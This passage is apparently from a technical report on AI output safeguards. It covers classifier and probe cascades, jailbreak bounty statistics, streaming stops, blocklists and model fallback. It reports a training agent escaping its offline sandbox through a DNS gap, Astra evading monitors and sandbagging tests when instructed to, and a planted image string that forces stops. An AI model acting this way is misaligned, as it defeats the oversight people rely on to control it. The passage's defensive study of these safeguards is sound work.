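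The probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic and uses almost no compute itself. The cascade formula therefore gives a drop in compute from 0.43 to about 0.055, a factor of eight, which matches the reduction Anthropic reports.

In this table, a serious weakness means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Costs are relative to the system with separate input and output classifiers.

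| System | Guarded model | Relative cost | Refusals on real traffic | Serious weaknesses / attempts | Weaknesses per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.073% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.038% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 |
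| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 |

There is little doubt that the compute saving is large, but it didn't all come from the design. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, and the updated second-stage classifier alone accounted for a factor of three, partly because of more efficient software.

Anthropic compares its final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025. But its own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of exchanges, so the like-for-like improvement is about a third. The final system also refuses more often than the two before it, including the cascade, which refused 0.036%. Anthropic ran the final system in the background on a month of real traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026.

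### Does the final system resist attacks better?

The counts behind the last column of the table are 13, 2, 5 and 1, which are too small to support its suggestion that the final system is nearly four times as robust as the oldest one. One more success against the final system would have doubled its rate to 0.0101, the highest of the three newer systems.

If two systems were equally robust, successes should fall on each in proportion to the number of attempts. The oldest and the final system had 14 weaknesses between them, and the final system received 22% of the attempts, so it should have had about three. It would have had one or none about 15% of the time by chance. The same calculation gives 25% for the exchange classifier and 11% for the cascade, each against the oldest system, so none of the three comparisons is convincing alone.

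Pooling the three newer systems gives a firmer result, with 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts compared with 13 in 695,000. A difference at least that favourable would occur by chance 4 to 5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that exchange classifiers are harder to beat, but it is not evidence that any one of the three newer systems is more robust than the others. The true probability is probably higher than 4 to 5%, because attempts aren't independent, and one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea.

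Anthropic also changed the conditions for the last two systems. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. The larger prize and extra information should have helped attackers, which would make the later results more impressive. But the lower rewards for partial success may have discouraged people from submitting attacks that answered only six questions, which would make the later systems look better than they are. The systems also guarded different models, though the researchers think this had little effect because earlier work found that robustness depended mainly on the classifier.

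Other measures point in the same direction but also rest on small counts. Four attacks got the oldest system to answer all eight questions in the required detail, and participants estimated that these took an average of 27 hours each. One attack did the same against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. None succeeded to that degree against the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts. The bounty programme found no such attack on the cascade either, but outside experts found some with considerable effort and automated tools, so a count of zero from paid volunteers doesn't mean that no such attack exists.

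### Probes on very long inputs

Google DeepMind had a different problem when it built probes for its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes trained on short requests often failed on long ones. A long request may include an entire code repository, and the long test inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

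A probe that averages token scores over a long input misses a short harmful passage. If 200 harmful tokens score 5 and 900,000 harmless ones score −3, the average is −2.998. Using the highest score instead avoids this but makes false alarms more likely on long inputs.

The design that the researchers chose for further tests averages over windows of ten tokens, with learned weights *a<sub>j</sub>* that determine how much each token counts, and then takes the highest average:

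score = max over *t* of ( Σ *a<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub>* / Σ *a<sub>j</sub>* ), with *j* running from *t* − 9 to *t*

where *v<sub>j</sub>* is the score of token *j*. The results for several designs and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to act as a classifier, were:

| Classifier | Long harmless inputs flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
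| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe, weighted average of all tokens | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% |
| Chosen probe, highest ten-token average | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The linear probe that uses the highest moving average appears to detect attacks well, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The chosen probe handles long inputs about as well as Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It is much worse than Flash at detecting attacks that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose. A probe trained directly on long inputs did slightly better overall, but training it cost 22 times as much.

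DeepMind's cascade compares the probe's score with two thresholds. It accepts the request if the score is below the lower threshold, treats it as an attack if the score is above the upper one, and otherwise passes it to Flash. Anthropic's probe, by contrast, can't flag an exchange without a second check. When DeepMind's cascade deferred to Flash in 8% of cases, its error was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainties overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. "Error" here is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, so a company that weighs these mistakes differently might prefer a different design.

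Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini products. But they tested only user inputs and didn't try to flag a reply partway through.

### Probes that score every token of a reply

In *Stop Early, Spend Less*, Shu, Li and Xue (2026) describe a probe they built specifically for replies in progress. It reads one layer near the middle of the model and scores each token in under a millisecond. The probe reproduces most of a strong guard model's decisions, but the guard can be wrong, so this agreement doesn't establish the probe's accuracy. The researchers designed it mainly for speed.

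A model's activations may also show where a reply is heading before its words do. *AERIC* (2026) compares the path of the activations with what is normal for safe replies to the same kind of prompt. This could reduce the tendency to judge only the prompt, because an alarming request doesn't count as a deviation by itself. On two tests, the method was better at ranking harmful dialogues above harmless ones than the four-billion-parameter streaming version of Qwen3Guard. *TrajGuard*, by Liu, Liu and colleagues, found that during jailbreaks the activations show stronger and steadier signs of risk while the model writes than while it reads the prompt. If this holds generally, a probe that scores only the prompt misses some of the strongest evidence of risk.

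OpenAI deployed activation classifiers in July 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that they cover sensitive domains on two of the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is generating it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that they detect cyber abuse. According to a summary of the system card by NeuralTrust, an AI security company, a flag pauses the stream while a separate check decides whether to block the answer or resume it. If the check finds that the flag was a false alarm, the user still gets the whole answer after a short wait.

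OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models, and acknowledges that they cause friction for harmless users. The figure covers all the cyber safeguards together, so it doesn't measure the activation classifiers on their own. It also doesn't separate harmful activity from false alarms, and a lower threshold alone could produce such an increase.

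### When the guarded model changes

A text classifier can work on a new model without retraining, though its accuracy may change. A probe's weights, however, apply only to the activations of one particular model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The probes did no better than chance, even though the two models have the same number of layers and the same number of activations per layer.

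Smaller changes to a model can also make its probes less accurate. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, updated the models in twelve ways and tested the original probes on the updated versions. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. Storing the model's weights at lower numerical precision to save memory reduced the AUC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54% of cases, depending on the method. The AUC fell most for probes that detect personal information and least for probes related to refusals. In a smaller comparison, it fell by 0.082 for probes that read replies, as output classifiers do, and by 0.030 for probes that read prompts.

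Fine-tuning had usually moved the signal within the activations without erasing it, since probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the loss. Duan could also repair old probes without new labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and learning to convert the new activations into the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, though the standard was fairly lenient, with recovery of half the lost AUC counted as success. The method requires activations from the old model. Developers who store these should protect them because they can contain sensitive information from users' prompts, as *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) warns.

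A probe can stop working in practice even if its AUC is stable. If an update adds 2 to every score, the ranking of texts and the AUC stay the same, but the probe now flags every harmless text that had scored less than 2 below the threshold. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) looked for this failure in 18 comparisons between public model versions. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update and kept it afterward.

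In the worst case, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. Between two later versions, the scores moved the other way, so false alarms almost vanished but the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 74% to 37%. The AUC changed by less than 0.006 in both cases. Across all 18 comparisons, false alarms at least doubled in 10 and at least halved in one. Most of the increases came from turning a base model into an assistant, which a company would rarely do with a probe already in use. Among nine updates, mostly to models that were already assistants, false alarms doubled in two and halved in one.

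The false alarm rate is easy to correct. Shire and Kim recalibrated the threshold by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model, which brought the rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the nine comparisons where they report it. Converting the activations, as Duan did, wasn't enough by itself. With one common way of fitting the conversion, the AUC held up, but the false alarm rate at the old threshold was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case.

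Bakker and Louizos try to make the probe itself portable. They describe each text by how much its activations resemble those of several hundred fixed examples, called anchors. If *u* and *v* are the activations for a text and an anchor, the distance between them is the angle

*s*(*u*, *v*) = arccos( *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|) )

Two models may represent a threat with different numbers but still place it close to other threats and far from recipes. A probe that reads only these distances can be used on a new model once that model has processed the anchors. On two safety test sets, the AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.86 and from 0.88 to 0.84 when the probe moved between models. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, it fell to 0.58 and 0.67, not far above chance (0.5), although the 0.58 is based on very few unsafe replies. The anchored probes also held up better than ordinary ones after updates to the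 same model. The losses were larger when the researchers limited false alarms to 10%, and production systems allow far fewer.

A shift in the probe's scores would affect both stages of Anthropic's combined system. If an update lowered every probe score by 2, fewer exchanges would reach the second classifier, and the final scores of those that did would fall by 1.1. The developer would have to reset both thresholds, even though the text classifier had not changed.

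## How a hard stop ends a reply and what it leaves behind

Once a classifier's score crosses the threshold, software has to end the reply, notify the application that requested it and deal with any text already sent. Suppose an application built on one of Anthropic's models is streaming an answer about computer networks. The server opens the stream with an event whose stop reason is empty, because the reply has just begun, and then sends the text in pieces. Partway through, the classifier flags the exchange. The server stops generating tokens, sends an event with the stop reason `refusal`, and ends the stream.

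Anthropic gives developers a sample of what the application has received by then:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Text | "Hello.." |
| Stop reason | `refusal` |
| Category | `cyber` |
| Explanation | "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." |

The model had written only "Hello.." before the stop. Anthropic tells developers to discard such partial text. It may contain the start of the harmful passage, and even a harmless fragment can mislead. For example, a reader who gets the step that opens a firewall port, but not the later step that closes it, is worse off than one who gets no instructions.

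Text already on the user's screen stays there after a stop signal unless the application removes it, so the application must recognise the signal. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven reasons for a reply to end, which need different treatment. If a reply has reached its maximum length, the application can keep the text and ask the model to continue. After a classifier stop, it has to clear the offending turn before the conversation continues.

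Stops are easy to miss in bulk work. When a developer submits requests as a batch, Anthropic's system returns each stopped request as a success, so an overnight job to summarise 10,000 documents could report 10,000 successes with 30 summaries missing. Stops were also easy to miss in programs that let a model work as an agent, because developers had to search the stream for the signal. Anthropic now puts the stop reason on the agent's final result.

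A stop can also cost the customer money. Anthropic doesn't charge for a stop that comes before any output. Under the May 2026 version of its guide *Streaming refusals*, customers paid for the output tokens generated before a later stop. If a false alarm stopped a long answer halfway through, they paid for text they had to throw away.

### Four providers and their signals

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a request stopped for cybersecurity reasons returns an error with the code `cyber_policy`, which can arrive partway through a streaming reply. OpenAI applies this check to individual requests from organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain. It also monitors all organisations' activity over time and may temporarily revoke access if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. Requests from a suspended organisation also return `cyber_policy`, so the code may be unrelated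 to the content of the request that received it.

If a customer's application sends OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, OpenAI can suspend one user's access. Otherwise it may suspend the customer's whole organisation for seven days unless an appeal succeeds.

When a filter blocks a request to a Gemini model, the response explains the block and contains no reply. When a filter blocks the reply, Google Cloud returns an entry for the reply with a finish reason but no content. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists finish reasons for several filters, including two that customers can't switch off. Those two return `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`, which usually means child sexual abuse material, and `SPII`, which means sensitive personal information. The response still counts as successful at the HTTP level, according to *FinishReason*, an answer on Google's developer forum.

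Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service and adds its own filters. The classifiers described in its *Configure content filters* rate violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high, and by default the system filters content rated medium or high. Microsoft's *Content streaming* shows how a stop reaches the application.

| Provider | Signal | Category given? | Partial text |
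|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stop reason `refusal` | Usually, with an explanation | The application should discard it |
| OpenAI | Error code `cyber_policy` | Only in the code's name | May have arrived before the error |
| Google Cloud, for Gemini | Finish reason such as `SAFETY` or `SPII` | Only as far as the finish reason shows it | The content field is empty |
| Microsoft, for Azure | Finish reason `content_filter` | Yes, in the filter results | Depends on the streaming mode |

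Google's empty field works fully only when the reply comes in one piece. In a stream, an empty field in the last message leaves text from earlier messages in place, so the application has to remove it.

The four formats also make it hard to compare how often different providers' systems stop replies. OpenAI returns its `cyber_policy` stops as errors, while Anthropic and Google report theirs in successful responses, so a program that counts only errors or only finish reasons would miss some stops.

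### Holding text or checking it behind the display

A provider can hold text until a check has cleared it, or show the text while the check is still running. Azure holds it by default. The system collects each chunk of text in a buffer, runs the filters on it and releases it if it passes. If a chunk fails, the user gets an error instead of that chunk but keeps the earlier ones.

Amazon's Bedrock service offers the same choice, between what AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls synchronous and asynchronous modes. Synchronous mode, the default, scans every chunk before sending it. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), developers of agents built on Bedrock can also set how much text goes into each check. The default is 50 characters, and a higher setting means fewer checks but bigger chunks.

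The interval determines much of the delay. If a model writes 80 tokens a second, at about four characters per token, it produces 320 characters a second:

| Characters per check | Time to fill one chunk | Checks for a reply of 2,000 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.16 seconds | 40 |
| 200 | 0.63 seconds | 10 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 seconds | 2 |

The user sees nothing until the first chunk has filled and its check has finished. The pause is barely noticeable with 50-character chunks if the check is fast, but with 1,000-character chunks the screen stays blank for more than three seconds, and then a long paragraph appears at once.

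When Azure checks text before displaying it, the text can arrive slowly and in big chunks, which developers sometimes take for a fault. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a toolkit for building AI applications, covers these complaints and passes on a fix from users, which is to switch Azure to its asynchronous filter. The switch makes the text stream more smoothly, but it also removes the check before display.

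With the asynchronous filter, Azure sends each token immediately and runs the filters in the background. Microsoft guarantees that the stop signal will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending content. That is roughly 250 tokens, more than four times as many as reach the user in the earlier example of a half-second lag.

While the text streams, Azure also sends messages that contain no text but give the position in the conversation up to which moderation is complete. An application could blur or grey out everything after that position, which would restore some of the protection that holding the text back gives.

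In Microsoft's sample of a blocked stream, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the reply starts to appear word by word. The filters for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence all rate it safe. Then a separate detector for protected text flags the lyrics, and the stream ends with `content_filter`. The final message covers characters 65 to 1,056 of the conversation, so the user may already have received nearly 1,000 characters, enough for much of the song. Text that the filter flags late may fall outside Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, its promise to defend customers against copyright claims.

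Some protections work only if the text is held back until it has been checked. Bedrock can mask sensitive information, for example by replacing a phone number with a placeholder, but not in asynchronous mode, because the user already has the number by the time the check finds it.

Microsoft recommends that customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries hold text until it has been checked, and that internal programming tools and creative writing assistants check it after displaying it. But applications where one sentence can hurt someone, as in the bleach example, should hold the text even if the users are the company's own staff.

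### Fixed lists of strings

The simplest check uses no model, score or threshold. Software compares the reply with a list of forbidden strings, which are exact sequences of characters, and stops the reply when one matches. On Google Cloud, a Gemini reply that contains a term from a configured list ends with the finish reason `BLOCKLIST`.

The best-known example is from late November 2024, when users found that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". Whatever they asked, the reply broke off just before the name, and the application showed a message saying it couldn't produce a response. Users soon found other names with the same effect. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT wrongly said he was guilty in a bribery case he had helped expose. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom ChatGPT had invented an accusation of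 sexual harassment.

OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and within days ChatGPT could write the name again. Several other names stayed blocked for longer. OpenAI didn't publish the mechanism, but the evidence suggests it was a list of blocked strings outside the model. Replies stopped at the same words in every context, and the same models wrote the names normally through OpenAI's API. A trained refusal would have varied with the wording of the question and ended in a complete sentence.

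For someone like Hood, a string list has an advantage over a classifier. It guarantees that the exact name will never appear, so the model can't attach a false accusation to it, whereas a defamation classifier would have to distinguish false accusations from true ones. But the list also blocks every true sentence about him and every sentence about anyone else with the same name. A user can also get around it by asking for the name with hyphens between its letters.

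Someone other than the user can trigger such a stop on purpose. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside put "David Mayer" in faint lettering on an image of an equation. When ChatGPT read the image, the reply stopped, and a user who hadn't noticed the lettering would not have known why. A website owner could use the same trick to keep ChatGPT from summarising a page.

Stops from blocklists and fixed filters can be hard for a developer to trace. In a forum post, *Wrongfully blocked and flagged text as PROHIBITED_CONTENT and BLOCKLIST*, a developer reports that Gemini wouldn't translate a harmless lesson plan into Filipino, even with all the adjustable filters set to block nothing. The finish reasons in the title identified the type of filter but not the words that triggered it, so the developer had no indication of what to change. A single complaint is little evidence of how often this happens.

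### Removing text that the user has already seen

Replies that disappear after being displayed became familiar in January 2025, when the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted users around the world. People who asked DeepSeek's chat application about the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 or the status of Taiwan saw it write an answer, sometimes several paragraphs long, and then replace the whole answer with a single sentence saying the question was beyond its scope.

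This fits an application that deletes flagged text after a check that lags behind the display. DeepSeek's own service deleted the text, not the model. When people ran the model's released weights on other computers, its answers stayed on the screen. The model still often refused such questions or repeated the Chinese government's position because of its training.

The method was bad at keeping information from people. Users read the answers before they disappeared, and many recorded their screens. The disappearances also drew attention to the topics the filter covered.

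Removing text after it appears can still help limit accidental harm. A child who glimpses two lines of a violent story is better off than one who reads all of it. Microsoft advises developers who use the asynchronous filter to redact flagged text in their applications, which is technically the same as what DeepSeek did. Removal does not stop someone who wants the content from keeping it, since a few lines of code can save each piece of the stream as it arrives.

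### Pausing for a second check

OpenAI's additional safety checks on GPT-5.6 combine the two approaches to streaming by pausing a flagged reply until a second check is complete. According to an OpenAI help page from June 2026, users of Codex, the company's programming agent, see a notice that the request needs additional checks, which can take extra time. If the second check blocks the reply, they see the words "This content can't be shown".

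For most users this is better than holding every chunk, because harmless replies that raise no flag aren't delayed. However, as with any check that runs after text is displayed, text that appeared before the first flag has already reached the user.

Either the current exchange or the user's recent history can trigger the pause. If an account has sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that the system flags as risky, OpenAI may temporarily check every request from that account to the two larger GPT-5.6 models, including requests on other subjects. Someone who spent the morning analysing a computer virus might have to wait in the afternoon for help with a spreadsheet. New risky activity extends the period, so it has no fixed length. OpenAI planned to share an account's status between Codex and ChatGPT, so work in one could slow replies in the other.

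Repeated flags are weak evidence against a specialist, as the earlier example of a chemist showed, so a slower reply is a suitably mild response. OpenAI also says that a notice doesn't by itself mean it has found a violation. But the user can't clear the account quickly. A thumbs-down sends feedback without lifting the checks, and people who are repeatedly blocked have to contact support with the exact message, the time and the request ID.

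The newer notice, "This content can't be shown", also gives users less information. Some older versions mention "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk", or the equivalent for biology, but the newer one doesn't name a subject. This vagueness may slow an attacker who is testing the boundary, but it also means honest users don't know what triggered the block. OpenAI suggests trying again with a narrower request focused on defence or safety, but warns that rewording a request doesn't change what its rules allow. Users can also retry with Luna, a smaller model without these checks.

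### Stopping an action before it happens

When a model works as an agent, it can run commands, send emails and change files. An application can delete a partly written paragraph, but it can't unsend an email. To use a tool, the model writes a request, such as the name of an email program with a recipient and a message, and separate software carries it out. A check fits conveniently between these two steps, where it can block the action before it has any effect. The delay is also less annoying than in a chat because nobody is reading along word by word.

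OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to review every proposed tool call at this point. The software should reject calls outside the approved scope and hold ambiguous or high-risk ones for a person to decide. If the review is unavailable, the software should fail closed, meaning it rejects the call. For example, if a company has approved a test of its own web server, the software would allow a call to scan that server, reject one to scan a supplier's server, and hold one to restart the company's database until an employee decides.

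OpenAI employees who work with Codex generally have to use a similar check called Auto-Review, which evaluates potentially dangerous operations and refers them back to the user, according to the Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

OpenAI extended monitoring to its customers with GPT-6 Astra. Its *Safety overview*, published with the model in September 2026, states that the company monitors all of Astra's tool use outside OpenAI for misaligned behaviour, such as an agent exceeding its authority or getting around a security control. Unlike most of the classifiers discussed so far, which look for misuse by the user, this monitoring looks for misconduct by the model, which can happen even when the request is innocent.

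The system resembles one that OpenAI runs internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the internal version checks the reasoning a model writes before acting. Classifiers also monitor the model's internal state and pass suspicious cases to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored.

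Monitoring is also a weaker safeguard than reviewing each action beforehand, because an investigation that ends after an email has been sent can only prevent later ones. OpenAI presents monitoring as a way to see what its models do and as an extra layer of protection when the monitor detects something.

The monitor can also miss things. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks, and it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. Astra was also better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could mean that Astra behaves better or that it hides more. OpenAI's other alignment tests support the first explanation, but the flag count can't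 show which is right, because it comes from the kind of monitoring that Astra can sometimes evade.

### Stopping a whole job

An incident on 20 September 2026 showed why stopping a single action may not be enough. An agent in training at OpenAI was working on a task that involved searching for information, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agent found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Stopping the job took two and a half hours, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

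In November the company announced a faster way to stop such jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that keeps track of all research work in which a model generates output, and that halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the sequence:

1. A monitor detects a problem and sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
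2. Control Room marks the job as stopped.
3. The job asks for more model output, as it must do in order to continue.
4. The software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses.

The 35-second delay comes from the third and fourth steps. To avoid checking permission each time, the software stores a recent answer for a short while, so a stopped job can keep using an old approval until it expires. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

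An agent writing 80 tokens a second could produce up to 2,800 more tokens within the 35-second limit for a stop. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem, and a group of that size could write 28 million. But the limit runs from the decision to stop, and the steps before that decision may take longer. If Control Room had existed in September and had received an automatic stop order as soon as monitoring detected the agent, the job would have ended within about 16 minutes of the first outside message. Nearly all of that time would have gone on detection, and an instant stop would have saved at most 35 seconds.

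Because the refusal happens where the model runs, it works even if the researcher who wrote the job's program forgot to include a way to stop it. Control Room also fails closed, meaning that if it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until service returns. An agent therefore couldn't keep itself running by disabling the system. However, a fault in Control Room can halt all of OpenAI's research on its most capable models at once. That is probably acceptable for research, since a halted experiment can usually restart. Customers of a public service would feel such an outage immediately, but Control Room doesn't cover public services. OpenAI says that those run on a more centralised system, which already has its own means of withdrawing a model.

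## Handing a blocked request to another model

A hard stop leaves the user with no answer or with part of one. Fallback also stops the first model's reply, but a second model then answers the request.

Handing a blocked request to another model makes sense when the danger comes from the first model's ability more than from the subject. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which was good enough at cyberattacks and biology to help people do serious damage. Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, was already generally available. Suppose a hospital technician asks Fable how a recent attack on an email server worked. If Opus answers instead, it gives an attacker nothing they couldn't already get, and its answer may well be all the technician needs. Anthropic called this a far better experience than a refusal.

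Fallback also makes false alarms less disruptive for users, so a developer can set a lower threshold. Anthropic designed Fable's classifiers to be cautious. At launch, they sent most biology and chemistry questions to Opus, and fallbacks of all kinds occurred in under 5% of sessions.

### Which model answers

The second model depends on the first model and on the category of the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* give these destinations:

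| Category | From Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
| Development of frontier language models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No such classifier |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Cyber requests to Fable probably skip Opus 5 because Opus 5 has its own cyber classifiers, which would pass many of those requests on to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 answers most biology questions itself. Anthropic judges it less capable than Fable at long research projects and gives it biology safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.8.

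Competitors can use a model's internal reasoning for distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. When Fable 5 launched, suspected distillation requests went to Opus 4.8, a slightly weaker model whose reasoning may still be worth copying. Anthropic now blocks attempts to extract reasoning instead of passing them to another model.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a single document about computer viruses could trigger a switch to another model even when the user only asked for a summary of a folder.

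In Anthropic's own applications, fallback is on by default. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. Users who turn fallback off get a pause instead, and can edit the message or send it to a less capable model themselves.

### The handoff, step by step

Developers who use Anthropic's API have to switch fallback on. They can accept the model that Anthropic recommends for each category or list up to three of their own. With the recommended models, Anthropic describes this sequence:

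1. A classifier flags the exchange, and the server ends the first model's attempt.
2. The server looks up the category. If the category has no recommended model, the developer receives an ordinary classifier stop.
3. Otherwise, the server runs the same request on the second model.
4. The server returns one response that names the model that answered. A marker called a `fallback` block shows where the first model's output gives way to the second's, and gives both models' names and the category, such as `cyber`.
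5. The server records which model answered, for use in later turns.

With a developer's own list, the server tries the models in order. If classifiers stop all of them, the developer receives the last stop.

A request goes to the second model only when a classifier stops it. If the first model is overloaded, the developer gets an error. If the second model is overloaded, the developer gets the original stop, with the name of a model to try directly. A burst of flagged requests can therefore overload the second model and result in stops, unless the developer has reserved enough capacity on it.

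The fallback setting covers one request, so an agent that hands parts of its work to other agents has to set it for each of their requests too. Anthropic advises developers to count how many requests are stopped and how many a second model answers, and to raise an alert when the two numbers diverge.

### Continuing an answer or starting again

Suppose the technician's question goes to Fable, which writes "To see how the attacker got in, first check the server's logs for" before a classifier flags the exchange.

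If the application is streaming the reply, these words are already on the screen. The server inserts the `fallback` block after "for", and Opus 4.8 continues from there. Opus receives Fable's text but not Fable's reasoning or tool calls, so it may have to infer the purpose of the plan it is finishing.

If the application isn't streaming, the server leaves out Fable's output, and Opus answers the question from the beginning without receiving it. The customer still pays for both attempts.

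The unstreamed method gives a cleaner answer because one model writes all of it. It also removes any harmful text that Fable produced before the flag. In a stream, that partial text remains, although Anthropic tells developers to discard such text after an ordinary stop. The second model then continues from it, and a harmful opening might lead it to write more harmful text, though Opus has its own safety systems.

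Opus also writes the whole answer when a classifier flags a streamed request before Fable has written anything. The user waits a little longer for the first word because the stream can't open until Opus starts.

### Why later turns go straight to the second model

After a fallback, the flagged question stays in the conversation, so a classifier would probably flag the next turn as well, even if the technician only wrote "Thanks, now put that in an email." The customer could pay for a failed attempt each time.

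Anthropic avoids this with what it calls sticky routing. The server computes a hash, a short code derived from the conversation so far, and stores it with the name of the model that answered. When a later request begins with the same conversation, the hash matches and the server sends the request directly to that model. The record lasts for about an hour and applies only within the customer's organisation. Anthropic doesn't guarantee the routing, so an application has to be ready for the first model to try again.

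These later replies contain no `fallback` block, because no classifier stopped anything on that turn. A developer who counts only the blocks would credit Fable with answers that Opus wrote. The record of attempts at the end of each response shows which model ran.

In Anthropic's own applications, the conversation stays with the second model until the user switches back. Switching back may trigger another fallback if the flagged message is still in the conversation. Editing that message often helps.

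Anthropic has also started charging for some requests that are stopped before any output. The charge applies in biology, frontier model development and reasoning extraction, where Anthropic says its false alarm rates are lowest. It makes testing the classifiers with thousands of requests expensive. Such stops remain free in cybersecurity, which suggests that Anthropic is less sure of those flags.

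### OpenAI's routing of coding requests

OpenAI used a similar method for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks introduced in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026). It was the first model the company treated as highly capable at cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers screen for suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

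At first, the checks generally applied to whole accounts. If the system flagged a programmer's account, they could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex for all work until they verified their identity through the Trusted Access programme. OpenAI said it planned to judge individual requests instead in most cases.

The routing also began before OpenAI had finished building the notices. A statement quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* says only that the company planned to add them. A post titled *Ask HN* (2026) describes how a subscriber noticed on 12 February that Codex had become slower and felt different, then switched on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. The response data included the model's name, but few people read such data while they work.

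During the same period, a bug caused the system to flag some users who had done nothing suspicious. OpenAI appears to have fixed it soon afterwards. Without a notice, users couldn't easily tell whether they had been flagged by mistake, flagged correctly, or whether the service was just slow.

By April, the system resembled Anthropic's more closely. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a guide on a personal website, describes a system that reroutes only the request a classifier flagged and notifies the user. After repeated flags, the system could still reroute every request from an account until the user verified their identity or the restriction expired. The guide also cites dozens of complaints from programmers who said legitimate work had triggered the classifier.

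### ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations

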